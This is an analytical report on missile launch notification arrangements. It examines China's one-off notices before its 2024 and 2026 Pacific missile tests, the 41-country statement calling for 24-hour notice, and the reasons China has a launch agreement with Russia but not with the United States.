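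Five countries form ten pairs, and seven of those pairs already have some kind of standing commitment on launch notification. The Code covers the six pairs among the United States, Russia, France and the United Kingdom, and the 2009 agreement covers China and Russia. The three pairs without a commitment are China with the United States, France and the United Kingdom. A five-power arrangement might have strengthened the existing commitments, but the only new exchanges would have been between China and the three Western powers. Although the arrangement would have been multilateral, China would have had to make nearly all the changes. In return, it would have received notice of American, British and French launches, which it has no standing right to receive because it is not a member of the Code.

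American officials have argued that the other four already meet a common standard. All four have joined the Code and so accepted the same political commitment, but they do not all have the same rules on deadlines, which missiles are covered and what a notice must contain. Only the United States and Russia must give each other at least 24 hours' notice and an area of impact, under their 1988 agreement. Alberque and colleagues recommend that the United Kingdom propose a notification system among itself, France and the United States, a recommendation they would have little reason to make if those three countries already had a satisfactory system.

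China is not known to have answered Sullivan's proposal directly, and it gave no substantive reply to the bilateral offer that November. Kommersant attributes the failure of the five-power proposal to tense relations among the five. Russia's war in Ukraine and its suspension of New START cannot have helped. But Russia and the United States kept notifying each other of launches throughout this period, so tension alone does not prevent such exchanges. China's unwillingness to accept a routine duty to notify the Western powers was probably the larger obstacle.

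Alberque and colleagues still prefer the P5 to a three-way agreement between China, Russia and the United States. Russia insists that any nuclear arms control talks beyond the bilateral level include France and the United Kingdom, and China agrees. One of their suggestions is to extend a Western three-power system to Russia, which would leave China as the only one of the five outside it. Those four already belong to the Code, so the system would produce little new information and would mainly put pressure on China. Russia seems unlikely to take part while it publicly defends China's missile tests.

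## China's one-off notices before its Pacific tests of 2024 and 2026

China fired long-range missiles into the South Pacific in September 2024 and July 2026. Before each launch it warned the United States and several other governments, although no agreement with them required it to. American officials welcomed the 2024 warning and asked for a standing agreement. In 2026 they complained that the warning was late and vague, and 40 other countries joined them in a public statement.

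### The ICBM test of September 2024

On 25 September 2024 China launched an ICBM with a dummy warhead from the southern island of Hainan. *China Conducts Rare ICBM Test Over Pacific* (Kuramitsu, 2024) reported that the warhead landed about 11,500 km away, north of Tahiti and near French Polynesia's exclusive economic zone. China had not fired a missile into international waters since 1980. Several analysts thought the missile was a DF-31AG, which has a maximum range of about 11,700 km. China is not wide enough for such a flight, so its desert tests can't fully imitate an attack. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists said the Pacific launch let China try the missile with "a full attack profile".

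China warned the United States, Australia, New Zealand and France, but it is unclear how far in advance. Maloney says 24 hours, while Rodgers and colleagues say less. None of the four governments seems to have published when it received the message. The two accounts may be close, since a writer could round 23 hours up to a day.

Both Maloney and Rodgers and colleagues say China also warned Japan or its coast guard. But the Japanese government denied receiving any warning of a missile. Its chief spokesman, Yoshimasa Hayashi, said there was "no notice from the Chinese side in advance", according to Space Daily's *Japan not notified of ICBM test by China* (2024).

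Japan had received only a hazard notice. On Monday, two days before the launch, China told the Japan Coast Guard to expect falling "space debris", DW reported. The coast guard then warned ships about areas north-west and east of the Philippine island of Luzon and another in the South Pacific, between 7 a.m. and 1 p.m. on Wednesday, according to Jiji Press's *Japan on High Alert after China's ICBM Launch* (2024). The launch took place within that period, at 9:44 a.m. Japan time (8:44 a.m. in Beijing), according to China's defense ministry.

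The hazard notice therefore reached Japan at least 33 hours before the launch. It gave ships' captains enough information to avoid the area. But it attributed the danger to debris from a space rocket, so a Japanese radar officer who knew of it would have expected a satellite launch, not an ICBM.

French Polynesia, a self-governing French territory, also complained. Its president, Moetai Brotherson, said he was disappointed that nobody had told Polynesia a missile was heading for its waters. China may have thought it enough to tell the French government, or the French government may have failed to pass the message on. Kiribati, an island state in the same part of the Pacific, said it did not welcome the test.

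China and the United States disclosed little about what the notices contained. Chinese defense ministry spokesman Zhang Xiaogang said that China had published the times and places that ships should avoid and had informed other countries "through military and diplomatic channels" (Jiang, *China says it issued advance notice before ICBM launch*, 2024). At a Pentagon briefing on September 25, 2024, spokesperson Sabrina Singh would not say which channel China had used or how much warning it had given (Rev, *Pentagon Briefing on 9/25/24*, 2024).

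Singh called the notice "a step in the right direction" because it lowered the risk of misperception. She said the Pentagon would keep pressing for a "more regularized bilateral notification arrangement" that the United States had already proposed to China, covering ballistic missiles and space launches. The State Department had described the November 2023 offer as covering only strategic ballistic missiles. Singh may have been speaking loosely, or Washington may have widened the offer since then.

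Rodgers and colleagues write that all five governments they list as notified in 2024, including the United States, publicly condemned China's handling of the notices. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that the Pentagon welcomed the notice on the day and asked for more.

### The American notice of November 2024

Six weeks later the United States reciprocated by notifying China before a test of its own. It launched an unarmed Minuteman III from California on 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election. An Air Force crew aboard a Navy E-6B aircraft took part to demonstrate the system for sending launch commands from the air, according to Kirtland Air Force Base's *Minuteman III Test Launch Showcases Readiness*. The Air Force called the test routine, as China had called its own.

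Richard Johnson, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, spoke about the notice on 20 November at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. According to the transcript, CSIS's *Report Launch*, he said that the United States had "reciprocated that on a one-time basis" and had given China "very good advanced notice", but he did not say how many hours. He said that "an actual agreement in some format" would be better, and he wanted regular notices, "not a one-off here or a one-off there".

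Johnson also acknowledged that in September China had not warned "all of the parties in the region". The United States made the same point much more sharply in 2026.

Alexandra Bell, a deputy assistant secretary of state who spoke alongside Johnson, argued that the Chinese military gave notice because it knew the launch would attract attention and did not want anyone to misinterpret it. She concluded that China already agreed with the principle behind launch notifications, and that the two governments could move on to how the exchange would work. She was probably right about China's reasons, but seeing the use of a warning before one unusual launch is different from promising one before every launch, which China has refused to do.

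It is unclear whether the United States has notified China of any launch since its 2024 notice. The Kremlin confirmed that Russia had received notice of another Minuteman III test in November 2025, according to CGTN, but Beijing is not known to have confirmed receiving one. If the 2024 notice was the only one, China could fairly ask why the United States expected regular warnings from it without giving them in return.

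### The submarine test of July 2026

At 12:01 p.m. Beijing time on 6 July 2026, a Chinese nuclear-powered submarine in the South China Sea launched a missile with a dummy warhead. China had never before fired a submarine-launched ballistic missile into international waters. Rodgers and colleagues estimate that the missile flew about 7,300 km and probably crossed parts of the Philippines. They could not tell from the published photographs whether it was a JL-2, which would have been near the limit of its range, or the newer JL-3, which can fly more than 10,000 km.

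Accounts differ on where it landed. Monitors placed the landing between the Solomon Islands, Nauru and Tuvalu, according to Gulf News' *US, allies warn unannounced missile launches raise danger of deadly 'miscalculation'*. A note by nonproliferation.eu, citing Taiwanese sources, puts it about 300 km east of Tonga. A flight of 7,300 km fits the first location but not the second, which is more than 8,000 km from any part of the South China Sea.

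Rodgers and colleagues point out that the flight resembled a real attack. The missile came from waters that China protects for its missile submarines, and it flew a realistic path over thousands of kilometers. A missile fired from the same waters at Guam, where the United States has large bases, would start on a heading only ten to twenty degrees further north. American sensors could tell the two apart once the engines had burned out, but not in the first moments after launch.

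Submarine tests have caused alarm before. Maloney recalls that in 1980 the Soviet Union test-fired four submarine-launched ballistic missiles, and the American warning system projected that one was heading for the United States. Officials held an emergency conference to assess the threat. The two countries did not agree to announce such launches until 1988.

Hazard notices before the July launch suggest that China considered a second route. On Sunday 5 July, Chinese maritime authorities told the Japan Coast Guard that space debris might fall in an area south of Wakayama, in western Japan, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Voices Concern over China's Missile Launch* (2026). The area overlapped Japan's exclusive economic zone. It is more than 2,000 km north of the missile's actual path, but it would suit a launch over Japan from the Bohai Sea, in north-eastern China. Rodgers and colleagues think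 China may have considered a test on each route that day, but do not know why only the southern one took place. The northern route may have been a backup. China may also have wanted to keep foreign navies uncertain about its plans, or the debris warning may have concerned an unrelated space launch.

On Monday morning, a few hours before the launch, China's defense ministry told the Japanese embassy in Beijing that it planned to fire a missile. The Japanese government expressed serious concern and asked China to cancel the launch. Officials in Tokyo who combined this message with Sunday's debris warning would have had good reason to expect a missile to fly over Japan. The two apparently truthful warnings may have worried Japan more than one complete notice would have.

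The timing also gave the launch a political meaning, regardless of any notice. Australia signed a defense treaty with Fiji on the same day, and the Australian prime minister and foreign minister were in the Fijian capital when China launched the missile. Rodgers and colleagues suspect that China wanted to show its frustration with American allies. Several Pacific island governments criticized China more openly than usual, according to Island Times' *Australia joins U.S.-led rebuke of Chinese missile launch*.

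### How much warning China gave in 2026

Thairath's *U.S. Expresses Concern Over Chinas Intercontinental Missile Test Landing in Pacific Ocean* (2026) reported on 7 July that the United States had first responded by expressing concern about China's nuclear buildup and calling for arms control talks. A day later, a State Department official criticized the notice itself, telling Reuters that it had arrived "only a few hours before the launch" and lacked sufficient detail, without saying what was missing. The Straits Times carried the Reuters report as *US criticises China for short notice ahead of missile test*.

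On 11 August Victoria Nibarger, a State Department official, gave a lower figure at the Conference on Disarmament, a 65-country negotiating forum in Geneva. According to Mint (2026), she said that China had not warned every country the test might affect, and that those it did warn had "only two hours' notice at best". "A few hours" and "two hours" could both describe the message to Washington. But Rodgers and colleagues write that Australia had about 23 hours' notice, which, if correct, contradicts Nibarger's claim that no country had more than two.

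Other reports do not establish how many hours' notice Australia received. The Nightly's *Australia one of 40 nations to sign US-led rebuke* (2026) reports that Australia's foreign minister, Penny Wong, said China had informed her government ahead of time, but it does not give the number of hours. Eurasia Review's *More Than 40 Countries Urge 24-Hour Notice Before Ballistic Missile Tests* (2026), relying on the newspaper Stars and Stripes, lists Australia, Japan, New Zealand and Papua New Guinea as countries that China told several hours before the launch.

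Australia may have received two messages, as Japan did. Twenty-three hours before the launch was about 1 p.m. on Sunday in Beijing, and Japan's coast guard received its debris warning that same day. If Australia got a hazard notice on Sunday and a message about a missile on Monday, all the reports could be correct. However, Rodgers and colleagues describe the 23 hours simply as advance notice, and suggest that other countries near the landing area may have had as much warning. China may have given the most attention to those countries, in which case Nibarger overstated her complaint.

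Chinese officials have not given their own figure. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said only that China had released information "in a timely manner" and notified the United States and other countries beforehand, according to Global Times' *China rejects US-led statement on missile test notification, warns against ‘political manipulation’* (2026).

The table sets the two tests side by side.

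| | September 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch time in Beijing | 8:44 a.m., per Jiang | 12:01 p.m., per Global Times |
| Missile | Probably a DF-31AG, per Kuramitsu | JL-2 or JL-3, per Rodgers and colleagues |
| Launched from | Hainan, per Kuramitsu | Submarine in the South China Sea, per Rodgers and colleagues |
| Distance | About 11,500 km, per Kuramitsu | About 7,300 km, per Rodgers and colleagues |
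| Landing area | North of Tahiti, per Kuramitsu | Between the Solomon Islands, Nauru and Tuvalu, per Gulf News |
| Notice to the United States | 24 hours, per Maloney; less than 24, per Rodgers and colleagues | "A few hours", per a US official in The Straits Times; two at best, per Nibarger in Mint |
| Notice to Australia | 24 hours, per Maloney; less than 24, per Rodgers and colleagues | About 23 hours, per Rodgers and colleagues; several hours, per Eurasia Review |
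| Missile notice to Japan | None, per Japan's government in DW; less than 24 hours, per Rodgers and colleagues | The same morning, per Adnkronos |
| Debris warning to Japan | Two days before, per DW | The day before, per Adnkronos |

Japan was slightly better informed in 2026 than in 2024, because this time China told it about a missile. The United States almost certainly had less warning than before, which explains part of the change in its tone but probably not all of it. In 2024 the Pentagon praised a notice that may also have fallen short of 24 hours and did not go to every country in the region. By 2026 the United States had a new administration, and China had let nearly two years pass without taking up the request for a regular arrangement.

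### The statement by 41 countries

Nibarger also delivered the joint statement of 11 August. The text published by Norway's Mission in Geneva does not name China, but refers to "recent missile testing activity in the Pacific area" that did not follow the practices of most states. The signatories say that such testing without enough notice and detail is dangerous and raises the risk of miscalculation.

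Their main request is that countries "commit to participate in arrangements" for notifying affected states of ICBM, SLBM and space rocket launches. They want at least 24 hours' notice, with the same four details as notices under the Hague Code, and clear warnings to ships and aircraft. They mention the Code as "one such mechanism", so China could meet the request another way, such as through a bilateral agreement. A one-off notice would not be enough, however early, because it involves no commitment.

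The signatories also promise to "hold accountable" any state that falls short, but they do not say how. No court or inspector enforces launch notices, so in practice this can hardly mean more than further public criticism.

All 32 members of NATO signed the statement. The other nine signatories were Austria, Ukraine, Australia, Japan, the Marshall Islands, New Zealand, Palau, the Philippines and South Korea. Most are allies of the United States or have close defense ties with it, which made it easier for China to dismiss the statement as an American campaign. The Solomon Islands, Nauru and Tuvalu, the countries nearest the landing area, did not sign. Neither did Fiji or Kiribati, despite their complaints in 2024. Indonesia supported the call without signing, according to nonproliferation.eu.

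The version of the statement in Asia Pacific Defence Reporter lists 40 names instead of 41, with Moldova but without Austria and Slovenia. The Norwegian mission and the Latvian Foreign Ministry both published the list of 41, so the list of 40 was probably an earlier version.

In a separate statement in Geneva, the European Union similarly encouraged China to join the Hague Code "in the wake of" the submarine test, according to EEAS's *Conference on Disarmament*.

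### China's reply

Li Chijiang, China's ambassador for disarmament, rejected the statement at the same meeting. He called it "typical political manipulation and blatant double standards", according to China Military's *China rejects US 'political manipulation' over missile test notification* (2026).

He argued first that the Hague Code is voluntary and that China, which has not joined it, is not bound by it. Both points are correct. But the 41 countries asked China to accept a new commitment and did not accuse it of breaking the Code, so the fact that China is not already bound is no reason to refuse.

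Li described the notice as a goodwill gesture that others should not hold "hostage to geopolitical calculations". No agreement required China to warn the United States, so he was right that it had done more than it had to. The quality of the notice is still open to criticism, because a warning that arrives too late for a government to pass on fails in its purpose, even if nobody owed it. Rodgers and colleagues also report that Chinese diplomats presented the 2024 notice as evidence of transparency at the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China can therefore hardly object when others examine it.

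He also said that China conducts its tests in a "safe, standardized and responsible manner" and had taken care not to harm any country's interests. The hazard notices support the claim of safety, at least at sea, but "standardized" is harder to accept because China told Japan about a missile in 2026 but not in 2024, and both times it had first described the danger as space debris.

Li claimed that China has carried out only three ICBM tests, the fewest of the five recognized nuclear powers. Li was evidently counting only long flights into the Pacific, which *41 nations urge 24-hour advance notice for ballistic missile, space launches* (Gokce, 2026) lists as the tests of 1980, 2024 and 2026. The full number of ICBM tests must be higher, because Kuramitsu writes that China tested its ICBMs inside its own territory between 1980 and 2024. The US Defense Department counted roughly 135 Chinese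 ballistic missile tests of all kinds in 2021 alone.

Even then, the total is three only if the two missiles China fired into the Pacific in 1980 count as one test. Counted separately, they bring the total to four. The total also includes the submarine-launched missile of July 2026, so Li must have been treating it as an ICBM. That is reasonable given its range, but a full count would then also include China's earlier submarine-launched missiles that landed in China.

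On this narrow count, China may well have tested less than the other four. But the count leaves out flights over Chinese territory, about which China gives the outside world the least information. China's agreement with Russia also applies mainly to these flights.

Li had better support for his claim that the United States tests far more often at sea than China does. Global Times noted that the US Navy fired four Trident missiles off Florida in five days in September 2025, bringing the total of successful flights for that missile alone to 197. Li's claim also implies that the United States has tested more than Russia, which is less certain. But the number of tests has little bearing on how a country should announce them. If anything, a country that rarely fires missiles across the Pacific has more reason to give early notice, because foreign radar crews are less familiar with what its tests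 look like.

The two countries' test routes also differ. Robert Underwood, director of the Pacific Center for Island Security, told Newsweek that American missiles fly from the West Coast to the Marshall Islands without crossing island states, according to Eurasia Review. The Marshall Islands are themselves an inhabited island state, so the comparison favors the United States less than it first appears. Their government nevertheless signed the statement.

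Finally, Li said that the United States had failed to meet its own duty to give notice of launches. Neither China Military nor Global Times reports an example. The United States announces its launches to Russia and, after a late start, to the members of the Hague Code. The charge is stronger if Li meant notices to China, since the only one on record dates from November 2024. The United States would answer that China could receive notices regularly by joining the Code or accepting a bilateral agreement.

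Li spent the rest of his speech on issues unrelated to whether the July notice came early enough. He criticized the United States for leaving international agreements, expanding its nuclear forces and extending nuclear protection to its allies. He said that China keeps its own forces at the minimum its security requires and does not take part in arms races. He also objected that some signatories do not belong to the Conference on Disarmament, according to Global Times.

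China's Foreign Ministry repeated the charge of double standards the next day. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, urged the countries concerned to choose "sincere dialogue" over "irrational confrontation", according to Xinhua's *China urges relevant countries to stop abusing multilateral arms control mechanisms* (2026). He did not say what the dialogue might cover. Kommersant interpreted the response as a refusal to accept any standing duty to give 24 hours' notice.

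A Global Times editorial, which appeared in People's Daily's *Whom do 41 countries think they are scaring?* (2026), said in its headline that China's missile tests "don't need permission". The 41 countries had not asked for a right to permit or forbid anything, though Japan's request in July that China cancel the launch came closer to that. The editorial's more substantial objection was its suggestion that the demand for longer notice was an attempt to learn China's military secrets.

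The exchange in Geneva does not seem to have changed either side's position. No further Chinese missile launch into the Pacific has been reported since July, so it is not yet clear whether the criticism will lead China to give earlier notice of its next launch or none at all.

### Whether two notices make a practice

In international law, a custom becomes binding when states generally follow it because they believe the law requires it. China's notices do not meet that test, because China has given only two and insists that both were voluntary. By calling them acts of goodwill, Li made it harder to argue later that China had accepted a duty.

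The notices may still have created a reasonable expectation that China will warn the United States, Australia and New Zealand before its next Pacific test, since it warned all three before both launches. They can't expect a particular length of notice, because the warning to Washington shrank from about a day in 2024 to a few hours in 2026. They also have no reason to expect notice of tests inside China. If China still tests about as often as it did in 2021, the two Pacific launches are a tiny share of its tests. Many of the others involve short-range missiles that would not worry US officials, but some involve ICBMs.

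A one-off notice can prevent a false alarm about a single launch just as well as a notice under a standing agreement. Even two hours may be enough if the message reaches the radar crews. In 1995 the Russian crew at Olenegorsk did not know about a Norwegian research rocket, although Norway had announced it a month ahead. But a short notice leaves little time to pass the message on. In 2026 China told Japan's embassy in Beijing, which had to inform Tokyo, and Tokyo then had to inform the armed forces, all before noon. The United States and Russia send their notices directly between two offices that exist for this purpose. Ships and fishing boats also need more notice than radar crews because they may have to leave the area.

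The larger weakness of one-off notices is that an American officer who detects an unannounced Chinese launch can conclude almost nothing from the lack of notice, because China never promised any. An unannounced Russian ICBM launch, by contrast, would be a clear warning that something was wrong.

A government can also stop giving one-off notices at any moment, and is most likely to do so during a crisis, when a misread launch would be most dangerous. China has repeatedly suspended military and nuclear talks with the United States over Taiwan, and it could withhold a launch notice without suspending anything. A standing agreement can fail too, but ending one takes a formal decision, and the agreement between the United States and Russia has survived the war in Ukraine.

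Disagreements over a one-off notice are also harder to settle. If a Chinese notice to Russia is late or incomplete, officials can discuss it privately at their yearly meeting and compare it with the terms both sides accepted. In 2026, the United States had no agreed terms to cite and no regular meeting at which to raise its complaint. It raised the complaint in a public forum, where China treated it as an attack.

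## Why China notifies Russia by treaty and not the United States

China has committed to notifying Russia of missile launches but refuses to make the same commitment to the United States, and it has never publicly explained why. Analysts have proposed several explanations, but none fits every comparable case. The most important factors seem to be that Russia wanted notifications enough to accept narrow, confidential terms, and that China had political reasons to please Russia that did not apply to the United States.

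### What Beijing has said

The fullest official statement of China's position is the arms control white paper that its State Council Information Office published in November 2025. The office wrote that each country should decide voluntarily how much to disclose about its nuclear forces, based on its own security. It considered openness about "intentions and policies" the most useful kind at present, and gave China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first as the best example. A launch notice mainly gives a time, a place and a type of rocket, which the government considers less useful to disclose.

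The government also wrote that nuclear-armed states differ too much in their forces, policies and surroundings for any risk-reduction measure to suit them all. It said that creating crises while calling for lower nuclear risks is hypocritical. But it evidently does not object to launch notices in principle, because it listed the agreement with Russia and the 2024 notice among China's own confidence-building measures. Its doctrine allows it to sign with one country and refuse another, but does not explain why it signed with Russia and not the United States.

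Chinese officials have given more specific reasons for refusing other talks and agreements. In October 2026 Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said bringing China into nuclear disarmament talks would be neither fair nor reasonable, because its forces are on a different scale from those of the United States and Russia, according to UA.News' *China calls participation in disarmament talks unfair*. Chinese negotiators turned down an agreement on naval incidents because they thought it implied hostility. China cited arms sales to Taiwan when it suspended nuclear talks in 2024. Each of these reasons might also apply to launch notices, but officials have not publicly said so.

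It is also unclear whether China has officially complained that notices would help American intelligence. In the summary of their study, Alberque and colleagues write that China cited operational security and intelligence gathering when it resisted an agreement. But in their chapter on China and the United States, they call this only a possible reason and do not name an official who gave it. The chapter's more cautious claim is safer. Chinese state media have raised the concern, including in the Global Times editorial of August 2026.

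### Direction of flight

Many Chinese missile tests head towards Russia, and few head directly towards the United States. Alberque and colleagues give this as one reason China has a notification agreement with Russia but not with the United States. They write that China does not normally test missiles eastward, and that American tests over the Pacific do not threaten Chinese territory. If they are right, governments would be expected to agree to exchange notices where one side's tests could look like an attack on the other, and to see little need for notices elsewhere.

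This explains why Russia wanted an agreement and why the 2009 text covers only launches in certain directions, but it explains less well why China agreed, since most of the benefit went to Russia. The United States has also asked China for launch notifications, and China has refused.

American officers also have more reason to care about northward launches than the explanation implies. The shortest routes from China to the American mainland start out heading north and north-east, so the first minutes of a test in those directions could look like an attack on the United States as well as on Russia.

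The direction of China's launches does not seem to determine whether it will reach a notification agreement with the United States. Its two recent launches into the Pacific led it to send one-off notices, but in August 2026 it again rejected a standing duty to notify.

Launch direction can create a need for notices, but it is not enough to make two governments agree to exchange them. The hardest case for this explanation is the Soviet Union, which covered the same territory to China's north as Russia does now. China tested missiles for decades without a launch agreement with it.

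### What a notice would reveal

Alexei Arbatov, who heads the Center for International Security at IMEMO, a Russian research institute, thinks the United States wants to learn as much as possible about China's new ICBMs before China deploys them in large numbers. His colleague Alexander Yermakov told Kommersant that regular notices would let the Americans plan signals-intelligence flights, as they already do for Russian tests. Both were explaining American motives, but China would also have a reason to refuse if notices helped the United States gather this intelligence.

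The short notice that Washington says it received in July 2026 would have limited how many ships and aircraft it could move into place. A ship travelling at 20 knots can cover almost 900 km in 24 hours but only about 75 km in two. An aircraft can go much further in two hours, if it is ready and based nearby.

But China reportedly gave Australia, a close American ally that could have passed the message on, about 23 hours' notice of that launch. If China's main aim had been to keep American sensors away, it could have told foreign governments less.

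In 1988, Washington and Moscow accepted the same risk that the other would use launch notices to collect intelligence, since each still wanted to receive them. Alberque and colleagues list this risk as a disadvantage of both the American–Soviet and India–Pakistan agreements. They point out that the right to withhold some notices reduces the risk in China's agreement with Russia. The published American proposals have not offered such a right.

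Washington could test how much this concern matters by proposing post-launch notices alone, which come too late to help anyone position a ship or aircraft. If China refused even those, its objection would have to rest largely on something else. Washington is not known to have officially made this offer.

### A smaller force and its tests

A related explanation is that China hides many of its land-based missiles by moving them on trucks, and several years of regular notices could show where its units practice and how often. According to Alberque and colleagues, Chinese policymakers worry that such transparency would expose more about China's smaller nuclear force than about the larger American one.

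China's arsenal is still much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in January 2026 China had about 620 warheads, the United States 5,042 and Russia 5,420, as UA.News reported. But China promised to notify Russia, which has the largest arsenal of the three, of the inland tests that it discloses least to everyone else, so it is not guarding its secrets from every larger nuclear power.

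The confidentiality rule and the exemptions partly explain why China notifies Russia and not the United States, but Russia still learns about most of the tests. China must therefore consider Russia a safer recipient, so the relationship between the two countries matters more than the size of their arsenals.

China may also want to avoid drawing attention to how many missiles it tests. Alberque and colleagues suggest that China fears criticism, and note that it tested more ballistic missiles in 2021 than the rest of the world combined. The Pentagon published that comparison without any launch notices from China, so refusing an agreement does not keep the total secret. But without an agreement, China never has to confirm the figure, and its disarmament ambassador could claim in 2026 that it had conducted only three ICBM tests.

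The American proposal of 2023 would have revealed less about this total than China's critics sometimes assume, because it covered only strategic missiles and many Chinese tests involve shorter-range ones. Concern about revealing the total is a better explanation for China's refusal to join the Hague Code, whose members report their launch totals every year.

### Fear of a bolder United States

Some analysts think China sees a degree of danger as useful. If American commanders are unsure how China will react to a patrol near its coast, they may keep further away. Agreements that make accidents less likely could make patrols seem safer and so encourage more of them. Alberque and colleagues give this concern as one reason why China and the United States have no launch notification agreement.

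Official statements partly support them. In the white paper, the government objected to creating crises while calling for risk reduction. In June 2026, after two days of maritime safety talks in Hawaii, the Chinese military said it opposed "close-in reconnaissance and harassment", according to Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to ‘avoid miscalculation’* (2026). It added that good communication helped frontline troops avoid miscalculation.

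China's participation in those talks weakens this explanation. Rules for encounters between ships and aircraft affect American patrols far more directly than notice of an ICBM launch would. If China feared that safety measures would make the United States bolder, it had more reason to refuse the encounter rules than launch notification. But it accepted the encounter rules in 2014 and 2015, although it did not apply them in some of the waters it claims.

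China has since sought more arrangements of this kind. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Kang reported in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that Xi proposed a crisis communication mechanism with the United States and Russia in November. China may still want some uncertainty around the places it disputes, but it seems open to some measures that would make a clash with the United States less likely.

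### A model from the Cold War

American officials suggested an agreement on naval incidents like the one Washington and Moscow had signed in 1972, which prohibited dangerous maneuvers, set out signals for ships and provided for yearly meetings. China objected that copying it would imply a hostility that did not exist between China and the United States. According to Alberque and colleagues, the United States tried again in 2012, and China gave the same reason.

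The Chinese arms control expert Zhai Dequan had made a similar point in 2009, when he called the American–Russian type of launch agreement "offensive". On this view, China could sign with Russia because nobody would take the agreement as a sign of enmity, but an agreement with the United States would look like an admission that the two countries might go to war.

The American–Soviet model itself is unlikely to have been the problem, because China has accepted Cold War wording in agreements with a partner. Its 1994 agreement with Russia on dangerous military activities and their 2009 launch agreement both borrowed from American–Soviet texts.

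China has also accepted much of the substance of the American–Soviet agreements from the United States under other names. In 2014, China and other Pacific navies adopted a code for unplanned encounters at sea that used many of the signals from those agreements. China's memorandum with the United States that year and its 2015 annex on aircraft described improper behavior and emergency signals in a similar way. American negotiators thus found that they could get part of what they wanted by avoiding the comparison with the Soviet Union.

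Beijing has also changed how it describes the relationship. In its 2025 white paper, the government accused "a certain country", clearly the United States, of seeking absolute strategic superiority and provoking confrontation between blocs. It would now be difficult for China to reject a launch agreement by saying there is no hostility to manage. China's objection to Cold War models may explain how it prefers to word an agreement, but it only weakly explains why China has none with the United States.

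### Taiwan and the use of military contacts

In its 2025 report to Congress, quoted by Alberque and colleagues, the Pentagon described China as using military contacts to "punish or reward" the United States for its behavior. A government with that approach would prefer one-off notices to a standing agreement, because it could give notice when relations are good and withhold it after an arms sale to Taiwan without breaking a promise.

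China has often interrupted contacts with the United States because of Taiwan. It suspended maritime safety talks in August 2022 and resumed them only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. The Straits Times' *China threatens to cancel summit if US approves new arms sales* cited unnamed sources as saying that China warned in September 2026 that it would cancel Xi's visit to Washington if the United States approved new arms sales before it.

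China's contacts with Japan have had similar interruptions. The two countries were planning a hotline and a mechanism for incidents at sea when a dispute over the Senkaku Islands halted the work in September 2012. They signed an agreement in 2018, and the defense hotline opened in 2023. Interruptions are therefore not unique to China's contacts with the United States, though Taiwan causes them more often there.

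This explanation accounts well for the interruptions but less well for the periods between them. In 2014 and 2015, relations were good enough for China to sign several military arrangements with the United States, but not one on launch notification. Mint's *US Criticizes China Over Nuclear Missile Test in Pacific Ocean* (2026) reported that in August 2026 China rejected a standing duty to give notice of launches, while both governments were preparing Xi's visit. The two countries also held two rounds of maritime safety talks and a meeting on crisis communication that year. If China is saving a launch agreement as a reward, nothing the United States has done so far has been enough.

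Beijing may want a larger concession than Washington has been willing to make, such as an end to arms sales to Taiwan. That explanation would fit the evidence, but it would also fit almost any refusal, so it is hard to test. The safer conclusion is that China's use of contacts as leverage makes an agreement harder to reach and would make a signed one less reliable.

### The tie with Russia

The agreement with Russia also had value as a sign of friendship. The Chinese experts Li Bin and Li Daguang pointed to its political value in 2009, and China's defense ministry did the same when the two countries extended it in 2020.

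If this was much of the agreement's value to China, offering Washington the same terms would reduce that value. Its importance to China would also explain why Chinese officials talk more about what the agreement represents than about how the notices work.

Alberque and colleagues give a less friendly interpretation. They think China agreed after decades of Russian pressure and with "lingering mistrust" and possible future competition in mind. The public record shows Russian pressure in 2008 but not how long it had lasted. The two interpretations are compatible if leaders considered the relationship good enough for an agreement but not secure enough to do without one.

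Friendship alone cannot explain the agreement, as China's relations with Pakistan show.

### India and Pakistan

China and Pakistan are close partners, but they have no publicly known launch notification agreement. Alberque and colleagues list Russia as China's only bilateral partner for such notices. Pakistan is also outside the Hague Code, so it does not exchange notices that way either. The two governments could have a secret agreement, but it would serve little purpose if it were meant to advertise their friendship.

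Pakistan had less reason than Russia to ask for notices, because China does not usually test missiles towards it. China also has no obvious need for notice of Pakistani tests. The comparison suggests that a good relationship leads to an agreement only when at least one side wants the information.

India has a much worse relationship with China and many more agreements on military safety. The two countries fought a war in 1962 and still dispute their border. In 1996 they agreed to notify each other of exercises involving 5,000 troops or more near the line that separates their forces, and of military aircraft flying within 10 km of it. In 2005 they agreed to give at least 15 days' notice of the exercises. These measures did not prevent deadly fighting in the Galwan Valley in 2020, but local commanders kept meeting.

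None of the agreements between China and India covers missile launches. Alberque and colleagues say this is because neither country tests missiles in the other's direction. They add that the direction of a test may become a less useful distinction with longer-range missiles. India's Agni-V can reach major Chinese cities, although a test over the ocean does not look like an attack on them.

The border agreements show that China will agree to exchange regular notices with a rival when their troops face each other on the ground. This weakens the claim that China avoids safety measures because they imply hostility or encourage the other side. But China has been more cautious about links above the local level. India has wanted a hotline between the two countries' heads of military operations since 2012, and China has refused, partly because their armed forces are organized differently.

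China has no launch notification agreement with India or Pakistan, but there is no public record that either country asked for one. The lack of an agreement is therefore weak evidence of how China would respond to a request. The United States, by contrast, has asked repeatedly, and China has declined.

### Rivals that agreed

States can agree to notify each other of missile launches without trusting each other. The United States and the Soviet Union were still rivals when they signed their launch agreement in 1988, although relations were improving. In 2005, India and Pakistan, which had fought several wars, agreed to notify each other of ballistic missile tests.

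Fear of a mistake can give rivals a reason to cooperate that friends lack. Washington and Moscow each had warning systems that could detect the other's launches, and each wanted to avoid misreading them. According to Alberque and colleagues, the conditions that favor launch notification agreements include mutual concern about the other side's missiles and an interest in operating early-warning systems.

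China lacked much of this incentive when the United States first sought launch notices, because it had little ability to detect a distant American launch. It also had little ability to detect Russian launches in 2009, but its friendship with Russia gave it another reason to sign. This difference in what Russia and the United States could offer may explain China's choices better than any dislike of notices.

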